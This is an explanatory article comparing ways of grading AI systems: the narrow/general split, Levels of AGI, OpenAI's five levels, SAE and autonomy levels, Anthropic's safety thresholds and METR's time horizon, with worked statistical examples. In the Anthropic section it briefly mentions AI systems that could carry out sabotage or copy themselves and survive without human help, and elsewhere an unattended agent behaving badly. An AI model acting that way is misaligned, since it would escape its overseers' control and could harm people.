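# Ranking AI systems by capability level, compared with dividing them into narrow and general

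## Two ways of classifying AI systems

Researchers, companies and governments classify artificial intelligence (AI) systems by what the systems can do, in two main ways. A binary split separates narrow systems, which do one task or a clearly limited set of tasks, from general systems, which do a wide range of tasks. A capability scale ranks systems in several levels from weak to strong, usually by comparing them with people.

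Stockfish is a chess engine, a program that takes a position and returns a move. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People use it for writing, programming, mathematics and many other tasks.

The binary split classes Stockfish and AlphaFold as narrow and GPT-6 Astra as general. It also classes a weak chess program as narrow, so it doesn't distinguish that program from Stockfish. A capability scale does, and the best-known is Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*. Levels of AGI gives Stockfish and AlphaFold the top rank, "Superhuman", because each outperforms every human at its task. It gives the ChatGPT of September 2023 the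 lowest rank for an AI system, "Emerging", because at most tasks ChatGPT was only equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, although it could write a short essay about as well as a skilled adult.

Ranked by level alone, a program that can only play chess stood four steps above a program that could discuss chess, draft a letter and write simple code. This ranking makes sense as a measure of how well each system does its tasks, but not of how many tasks it can do. Morris and colleagues therefore give every system a level and also classify it as narrow or general. Chatbots have improved enormously since 2023, and people now disagree about where GPT-6 Astra belongs.

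### Performance and generality

Performance, which Morris and colleagues also call depth, is how well a system does a given task, usually in comparison with people. For any rank above Emerging, they compare the system with a reference group of adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. If the reference group were the whole population, the same program would rank higher.

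Generality is breadth: how wide a range of tasks a system can do at a stated standard. The standard is an essential part of the definition, because Morris and colleagues count only the tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. One can write this down. Let T be a collection of tasks, let p(t) be a system's performance on task t, and let θ be the standard. Then

G(θ) = (number of tasks in T with p(t) ≥ θ) ÷ (number of tasks in T)

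Suppose T is a set of 1,000 tasks, one of which is playing chess. Stockfish scores 1 in 1,000, even if the standard is the world champion's performance. A chatbot might score 900 in 1,000 if the standard is an unskilled person's performance, and 100 if it is a typical professional's (the chatbot's figures are invented). So anyone who calls a system general has assumed some standard, whether or not they mention it.

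A system's performance does not determine its generality, or vice versa. Stockfish has very high performance but almost no generality. SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program from 1971, had little of either, and Morris and colleagues list it as narrow and Emerging. The ChatGPT of 2023 was broad but weak at most things. Morris and colleagues found no system in 2023 that was both broad and strong, and they left every general rank above Emerging empty.

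An AI system can also get better at its tasks without becoming more general, and vice versa. A new version of Stockfish plays better chess but still plays only chess, while a chatbot that learns to read images can take on new tasks without necessarily getting better at the old ones. The two kinds of progress can still be related in practice. Morris and colleagues expect that a system that can learn new skills, and so become more general, may progress faster from then on.

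### Where the terms came from

The older terms "strong" and "weak" AI concern whether a computer has a mind, not how broad its abilities are. The philosopher John Searle contrasted them in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. In Searle's sense, a program that truly understood chess and nothing else would count as strong AI, while a program that could do every job in the economy without understanding any of them would not.

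The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence at practically any stage of industrial or military work, from managing a mine to planning a battle. The definition depends on whether a machine can replace people. Gubrud added that such systems need not be "conscious", which makes this definition very different from Searle's.

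Hardly anyone in AI research seems to have noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term was invented again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001. The editors learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after their book came out.

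The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was already using the term "strong AI" for roughly the same idea as AGI, but Goertzel had two objections to it. Searle had given the term a different meaning, and its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of systems like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which was "a rather strong chess player". Kurzweil avoided the second problem by pairing "strong" with "narrow", and "narrow AI" survived as the opposite of AGI.

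The distinction between narrow and general AI depends on more than the number of tasks a system can do. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes a narrow system as one whose intelligence depends on a specific set of tasks, that cannot apply what it has learned in very different contexts, and that cannot interpret its task flexibly in light of the wider world. If the task or its setting changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram the system before it works as well as before. Whether a chatbot is narrow by this standard is debatable. Goertzel regarded the language models of 2023 as narrow AI with a huge scope, since they covered much of what people had put on the internet.

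### AGI and superintelligence

AGI now roughly means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that don't require a body. Definitions differ enough that a system could qualify under one but not another. According to Burnell and colleagues, the book edited by Goertzel and Pennachin required an AGI to be able to learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when it was built. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Morris and colleagues, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires a system to outperform people, while others require it only to match them. It also counts only work with economic value, which may leave out some of what people mean by intelligence.

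A general system under the binary split is therefore not automatically an AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, however, argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGIs, because generality is the key property and the models plainly had it. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth has to come with performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but does not reliably get it right is not yet general in the way that matters. Their label "Emerging AGI" blurs this point a little by including the term AGI, but they consider their next general rank, "Competent AGI", the best match for most earlier ideas of AGI. No public system had reached that rank in 2023.

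The term "AGI" has since spread beyond the research literature. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes it as a once technical term whose meaning has drifted. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

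Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a general system that exceeds people across almost all tasks. Definitions differ on whether it must exceed individuals or large organisations. Morris and colleagues make it the top rank of their general column, separate from AlphaFold and Stockfish, which are each superhuman at only one task. But *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press, treats superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as the same thing.

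The US government now uses "superintelligence" in a sense unrelated to either classification. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an order of September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term, "Super Intelligence", covers whatever US law already defined as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people set, so it seems to cover both Stockfish and spam filters.

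### Categories, ordered scales and quantities

Whether we can do arithmetic with the number in "Level 4" depends on the kind of scale it comes from. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinctions between scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). The everyday examples below come from *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a later summary of his scheme.

| Kind of scale | What one can compare | Everyday example | Example from AI |
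|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal (a category) | Same or different | Numbers on players' shirts | Narrow or general |
| Ordinal (an ordered scale) | More or less | Hardness of minerals | Level 2, Level 4 |
| Interval (a quantity with no true zero) | How much more | Temperature in Celsius | A chess engine's Elo rating |
| Ratio (a quantity with a true zero) | How many times more | Length | Number of test problems solved |

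Capability levels rank AI systems in order without measuring how far apart they are, much like the scale geologists use for the hardness of minerals. That scale runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and each mineral ranks above the ones it can scratch. Corundum is at 9, yet instruments show that diamond is several times as hard.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, do better because the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76 per cent, whether the players are at 1400 and 1600 or at 2400 and 2600. Even so, a player at 2400 is not twice as good as one at 1200, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. The textbook *Introductory Statistics* explains that a score of 30 represents twice as much of something as a score of 15 only if zero on the scale means none of it.

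In the framework of Morris and colleagues, Level 2 begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and Level 4 at the 99th. A Level 4 translation program is better than a Level 2 one, but it can't be called twice as good. Although 99 is about twice 50, a percentile shows how many people a system outperforms, not how much skill it has. Level 0 isn't a true zero either, because it covers software that isn't AI, such as a calculator, which is far better at arithmetic than any person.

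Averages have the same problem. Suppose that system A is at Level 1 in one ability and Level 4 in another, while system B is at Level 2 in both. A's average is 2.5 and B's is 2, so A looks stronger. If the four levels are renumbered 1, 5, 6 and 7, their order is the same and neither system has changed, but A's average is now 4 and B's is 5. Which system looks stronger therefore depends on the numbering. For this reason, Stevens's scheme allows medians on an ordered scale but not means. Statisticians have long disputed such rules as a guide to data analysis, and Velleman and Wilkinson renewed the criticism in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, but the renumbering problem exists whether or not one accepts Stevens's categories.

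It is not obvious where the binary split belongs in the table. It is a simple category if narrow and general systems are different kinds of thing. Goertzel has defended a view of this sort, the "core AGI hypothesis", which holds that building a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is qualitatively different from building a narrower one. If he is right, a performance scale could be extended forever without marking the boundary that matters most. AI researchers are far from agreeing on the hypothesis. Burnell and colleagues describe the Levels of AGI framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. In that case, "general" is more like "tall", a useful word for one end of a range with a cut-off that somebody had to choose, and the split loses information that a finer scale would keep. The two methods therefore need to be compared by what each reveals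 and hides about a system, and by whether either can replace the other.

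## What different capability scales grade

Scales for AI often have a similar format, with five or six numbered levels, but grade different properties. On one scale, "Level 5" is a car that drives itself wherever a person could, while on another it is software that does the work of a whole organisation. The table lists six ways of grading AI systems and shows where the chess engine Stockfish would stand on each.

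| Scale | What it grades | Where Stockfish stands |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence | Breadth at the first step, performance at the second | Bottom stage |
| OpenAI's five levels | The kind of work a system can take on | Unclear |
| SAE levels of driving automation | How driver and vehicle divide the driving | Nowhere |
| Google DeepMind's levels of autonomy | How a person and an AI system divide a task | Depends on how a player uses it |
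| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels | Danger at first, now protective measures | Lowest level, in the original version |
| METR's time horizon | The length of task a model can complete | No horizon, because it can't do any of METR's tasks |

### The three-stage ladder

Popular accounts of AI often describe a progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. This scale combines two kinds of progress. A system gets from narrow AI to AGI mainly by becoming broader, and from AGI to superintelligence by becoming better at what it already does.

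Every narrow system is therefore on the bottom stage, however good it is, so AlphaFold shares that stage with spam filters.

The ladder also has no stage for a system that is broad but weak, such as ChatGPT in 2023. This gap helps explain how Goertzel could call that year's language models narrow while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called them AGI. Anyone limited to those two labels must overlook either the models' breadth or their mistakes.

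The evidence needed to show that a system had taken the second step depends on the definition of superintelligence. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that OpenAI has talked about superintelligence as more intelligent than all humans put together. Morris and colleagues require only that a system do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. A system that outperformed every individual scientist, but not the world's scientists working together, could meet Morris and colleagues' definition but not OpenAI's.

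### OpenAI's five levels

In 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale for tracking progress towards AGI. As Goldman describes it, Level 1 covers conversational chatbots. Level 2, "Reasoners", covers systems that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools. Level 3 covers agents, which can take actions, Level 4 covers AI that can aid invention, and Level 5 covers AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI's executives reportedly told employees that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

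These levels rank systems by the role they could play, from conversation partner to whole company, but are much vaguer about how well a system must perform that role. Level 2 has a reference group, people with a doctorate-level education, but the short descriptions of the other levels don't. At Level 3, an agent might qualify by taking actions even if it makes mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight. At Level 4, it is unclear how much a system must contribute to an invention, since even a spreadsheet can help an inventor.

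The order of the levels is also an assumption. It may be a reasonable guess about how chatbots develop, but other systems don't have to follow it. AlphaFold has helped biologists make discoveries, which sounds like Level 4, but it can't hold a conversation, which is Level 1. The scale has no definite place for narrow systems like this.

Goldman's main complaint was that AGI appeared nowhere on the scale. It might be Level 5, Level 4 or some later Level 6. Superintelligence was missing as well. Leaving out AGI mattered because a great deal of money depended on when OpenAI reached it. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, its board decided when that had happened, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point.

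### Driving automation and autonomy

Many AI scales take their format from the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's levels describe how driving is divided between the driver and the vehicle. Morris and colleagues cite them as a precedent for their own levels because SAE's made it easier to discuss policy and progress on self-driving vehicles.

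| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Vehicle does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Vehicle | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Vehicle | Vehicle | Driver, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Limited conditions |
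| 5 | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Wherever a person could drive |

A vehicle moves up this scale by taking over more of the driver's tasks, not by performing them better. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. Two robotaxis can both be at Level 4 even if one crashes ten times as often. A Level 2 car may well steer more skilfully than a slow Level 4 shuttle on a university campus, but the shuttle ranks higher because nobody on board has to watch the road.

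SAE's scale covers only driving, so it can't rank Stockfish or ChatGPT. Even a vehicle at its top level, Level 5, is a narrow system. Morris and colleagues estimate that such a vehicle would be at Level 4 or 5 of their own performance scale. They borrowed the numbered levels from SAE but used them to grade performance instead of how much of the driving is automated.

Their separate scale of autonomy is closer to SAE's idea. It also has six levels, and it describes how a person and an AI system share a task:

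- **Level 0, no AI.** A person does everything, for example sketching with a pencil.
- **Level 1, tool.** The person controls the task and leaves small chores to AI, such as checking grammar.
- **Level 2, consultant.** The AI does something substantial, but only when someone asks, such as summarising a set of documents.
- **Level 3, collaborator.** Person and AI work as equals, as when a chess player trains with a chess program.
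- **Level 4, expert.** The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the work. The example is scientific discovery, such as work on protein folding.
- **Level 5, agent.** The AI works by itself. In 2023 Morris and colleagues gave autonomous personal assistants as the example and considered them still out of reach.

Narrow systems fit on this scale much better than on OpenAI's, and they can rank high on it. Their level depends on how people use them. A player who asks Stockfish about a single position is using it as a consultant, while one who trains with the same program every day is using it more like a collaborator.

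Morris and colleagues describe higher autonomy as "unlocked" by capability but not determined by it. For each kind of use, they estimate which performance levels make it possible or likely to succeed. A narrow system is likely to work as a consultant once it reaches Expert, the 90th percentile of skilled adults, while a general system needs only Emerging, the lowest AI rank. The lower threshold makes sense because general systems perform better at some tasks than others. A chatbot that is Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at summarising documents, and people can consult it for that task.

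People may also choose less autonomy than a system could handle. Even if every car could drive itself, some people would still drive manually to learn, to take a driving test or for fun. A company can also give a system more autonomy than it can handle by letting a weak system run unattended. Morris and colleagues partly exclude this case by assuming that a Level 5 agent acts as people want without constant supervision and consults them when appropriate. This leaves it unclear where to put an agent that runs unattended and behaves badly, because it fits the short description of Level 5 but not this assumption.

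### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. It modeled them on biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles. Each ASL originally combined a degree of danger with measures to contain it. The leading chatbots of 2023 were at ASL-2, while *Anthropic Updates Responsible Scaling Policy with Clearer Safety Tiers* gives a chess bot as an example of ASL-1. Stockfish was at the bottom of this scale, despite its top rank for performance, because nobody can do much harm with it.

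The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic has since abandoned most of the scale. In October 2024 the company stopped applying ASLs to models and kept the term for groups of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define each new level's tests in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might become dangerous in biology long before it can automate AI research, or the reverse, but a single scale has to put one before the other.

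Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the protections on its existing models, but it now tracks danger with four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if a well-funded team could use it to develop new weapons of this kind in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people. The third covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Whether a system crosses it depends on the system's abilities, how much people rely on it and what they let it access. The fourth covers the automation of research, for now AI research in particular.

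Neither weapons threshold requires breadth. A specialised biological model that designed proteins or viruses better than any expert, but couldn't write a letter, could supply the one skill that a team of trained biologists lacks. That could make it more useful to them than a chatbot that can discuss every subject at textbook level. The chatbot may be more useful to a beginner, who needs help with many different steps and may not be able to operate the specialised model. How dangerous a system is therefore depends partly on who uses it.

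Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed these thresholds by weighing the evidence, and no test score decides it automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model has crossed the first weapons threshold but not the second. Anthropic also released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards for general use. The two would share a rank on a capability scale because they differ only in what Anthropic allows them to do.

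Anthropic's threshold for automated research has moved furthest from grading individual models. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects them to, and automation could plausibly account for much of the speedup. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so in Anthropic's example a ninefold gain per year would become an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

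The second route depends on the pace of research, so Anthropic can reach the threshold even if no existing model has. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how this happened. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Outsiders can also interpret the evidence differently from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

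### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a continuous scale called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using a success rate of 50 per cent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. There are more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The model then attempts each task six times, with a test setup that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person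 needs. One can write it like this:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is h, because p(t) is one half when t equals h. Suppose that h is 8 hours and β is 0.7 (both numbers are invented). The model's chance of completing a 2-hour task is then about 80 per cent, so its 80 per cent time horizon is about 2 hours. Because both figures describe the same model, a time horizon means little without its success rate.

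A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a 2-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every 2-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project well.

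METR's time horizon also works poorly for narrow systems. Stockfish can't attempt any of METR's software tasks, so it has no horizon on them. One could make a set of chess tasks instead, but human time can measure a task's difficulty only if people can finish the task. No amount of extra time would enable a person to play as well as Stockfish, so the curve of Stockfish's success rate against human time would never fall to 50 per cent.

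The strongest models are also becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contain few very long tasks and that many of the human completion times are guesses. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't determine an upper limit for the model's abilities.

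*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can check is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does work that requires judgement.

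*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is already very large. Naam compares horizons at 80 per cent success with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI, and finds that the horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. But these horizons were extrapolated from another index of test scores, not measured by METR. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and some from real work being messier than a test.

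A model with a 10-hour time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a 5-hour horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem, because each one measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. If so, time horizons measure task length on a continuous scale but can only rank AI systems by capability.

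The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single estimate. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error in those times could lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

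### What fixed steps add and what they lose

The simplest benefit of steps is that they have names. A passenger can learn from the name "Level 4 taxi" that nobody needs to sit behind the wheel, and few people would get as much from a fitted curve. Steps also provide triggers for action. A contract or a safety policy needs a point at which something has to happen, and a rising line doesn't have one. Microsoft's licences needed a boundary called AGI for this reason. An early version of Anthropic's policy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as its reference point for autonomy.

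Sorting models into levels hides differences within each level. A policy with a single boundary at 8 hours treats models with horizons of 1 hour and 7 hours alike, but separates a model at 7.9 hours from one at 8.1. Measurements are far too rough to separate the last two. For Claude Opus 4.6, a boundary at 8, 16 or 40 hours would fall inside the confidence interval, so nobody could be sure which side the model was on.

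Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research. It concluded that the model hadn't, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had already promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible trigger, because it is easier to tell whether a new model is stronger than an old one than how close it is to a danger nobody has yet seen.

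A scale can also put a step at the wrong level. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. By October 2024 the company had decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads only to further tests and preparation.

Mistakes like this are easier to correct when the levels are based on a measurement. A regulator that moved a boundary from 4 hours to 8 could use METR's existing results to reclassify every model. OpenAI's five levels aren't based on a measurement, so anyone who moved the line between an agent and an inventor would have to judge every system again.

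## How the Levels of AGI framework turns performance into a level

Levels of AGI has one clear advantage over OpenAI's five levels because its levels could be measured. Most of them are percentiles of human performance. To place a system, an evaluator gives the same task to the system and a group of people, calculates what share of the people the system outperforms, and looks up the level. The result depends on who the people are, how many take the test and what tools they may use. For a general system, it also depends on which tasks count, and Morris and colleagues didn't list them.

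### Five levels in two columns

Morris and colleagues presented the framework at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, but their example systems date from September 2023. They describe the levels they assign to these systems as approximate. They first called Level 4 "Virtuoso" and later renamed it "Exceptional".

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
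| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Software that hands tasks to people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Detectors of abusive comments; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI, which answers questions about images; IBM's Watson; the best language models, for some tasks | None yet |
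| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The examples in the table date from 2023. Google still uses the name Gemini, for instance, but its current models have little in common with the one listed. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2025 update of the paper still rated the leading systems as Emerging.

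Emerging is the only AI level defined by comparison with unskilled people, and it covers a wide range. A system at the 20th percentile of professional translators is far better than someone who doesn't know the language, but it is presumably still Emerging because Competent starts at the 50th percentile.

The framework keeps the binary split between narrow and general systems as the columns of its table. Placing a system therefore still requires deciding whether it is narrow or general, and the performance levels don't help with that decision. Generality could come in any number of degrees, but the table allows only two. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead.

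The framework places the best language models of 2023 in both columns, as Emerging general systems and as Competent narrow systems for tasks such as short essays and simple coding. So "narrow" sometimes describes the tasks chosen for grading rather than the system.

### What counts as evidence

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. Two of these explain the table's layout: a definition should cover both generality and performance, and it should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single end point. With stages, the table can place rival definitions of AGI at different levels. AGI as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used the term is Emerging AGI in the table, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI.

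Under the remaining principles, only a system's results count towards its level. How it gets them doesn't matter, and neither does whether it is conscious. Stockfish examines millions of positions before a move and a grandmaster examines very few, but they are compared by who wins.

To count as AGI, a system needs metacognitive abilities, which concern its own thinking and learning. Examples are learning a new task and knowing when to ask a person for help. Physical skills would make a system more general, but they aren't required.

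The framework rates a system by what it can do, even if nobody uses it. Otherwise, a law against AI doctors would lower the rating of a medical system that hadn't changed. Morris and colleagues also want tests to resemble real tasks that people value, even though such tasks are often harder to score automatically.

These two principles can conflict, as they do for DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. Morris and colleagues rate it as Expert in their table, but they suspect that it was only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts needed to get its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use, which would presumably have made DALL-E 2 Competent.

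### Rating a general system

A general system may perform at different levels on different tasks, so Morris and colleagues rate it by the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must be at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and it can be Expert or Superhuman on some of them. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at a level above Emerging, but its overall rating was Emerging because most of its other abilities, including mathematics, were at that level. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the overall level as a floor and the system's special strengths as spikes above it.

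The share of tasks G(θ) on which a system meets a standard θ, introduced earlier to define generality, makes the rule easy to write down. Let θ_L be the standard for Level L, and let q be the share of tasks that counts as "most". Then

overall level = the highest L for which G(θ_L) ≥ q

Morris and colleagues give no value for q. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent despite being bad at some things. They mention 90 per cent only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set.

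The choice of q can change a system's rating by two levels. In an invented example, a system attempts 1,000 tasks and meets the Emerging standard on 990, the Competent standard on 850, the Expert standard on 600 and the Exceptional standard on 150. If "most" means more than half, as it does in everyday use, the system is an Expert AGI. If q is 80 per cent, it is a Competent AGI, and if q is 90 per cent, it is an Emerging AGI, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023.

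A system's level also depends on how the tasks are listed. Morris and colleagues suggest what the list should cover, such as language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity, but they consider a complete list impossible and recommend a benchmark that keeps growing. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 invented tasks are different kinds of programming, and the system is Expert at all of them. If the testers merged these into a single task, the list would shrink to 701 tasks, and the system would be Expert at 301, or 43 per cent. It would no longer be an Expert AGI, even if "most" only means more than half.

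The framework also leaves open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills were compulsory, a system that couldn't learn them would not qualify, even if it excelled at every other task.

Without a value for q, the share of tasks a system must pass, it is hard even to say what would disprove a claim to a level. Morris and colleagues write that this simply requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. But a q below 100 per cent allows some failures, and nobody knows how many a critic would have to find to show that the system falls short. They argue more convincingly that if a system passes most of a large benchmark, including new tasks that testers keep adding, its remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter much in practice.

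Because a single overall level leaves out so much information, Morris and colleagues also recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels behind it. Other rules for combining abilities would leave out different information.

### From a test score to a percentile

The level can be uncertain even for a single task, which looks much easier to grade. In another invented example, a company tests a translation system against 200 professional translators, and the system outscores 176 of them, or 88 per cent. That places it between the 50th and 90th percentiles, so it is Competent.

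The 200 translators are only a sample of the profession, though, and another 200 would have given a slightly different figure. If the company chose them at random, the usual approximation gives

standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.023

95% interval = 0.88 ± 1.96 × 0.023 ≈ 0.835 to 0.925

The interval runs from about 83.5 to 92.5 per cent. The Expert level begins at 90 per cent, so the company can't rule out that its system is Expert. To rule that out, it would need to test about 1,000 translators, assuming the system still outscored 88 per cent of them.

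This calculation covers only the uncertainty from which translators happened to take part. Burnell and colleagues list three other sources of uncertainty. The test tasks may be badly worded or too similar to one another, the test may not measure the intended ability, and generative AI systems can give very different answers when asked the same thing twice.

Testing for higher levels requires larger samples of people. A system exactly at the 99th percentile has about a 13 per cent chance of outscoring all 200 translators (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and one slightly below it has nearly as good a chance. Even a perfect result against 200 people is therefore weak evidence that a system is Exceptional. The system would have to beat about 300 people without a loss to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

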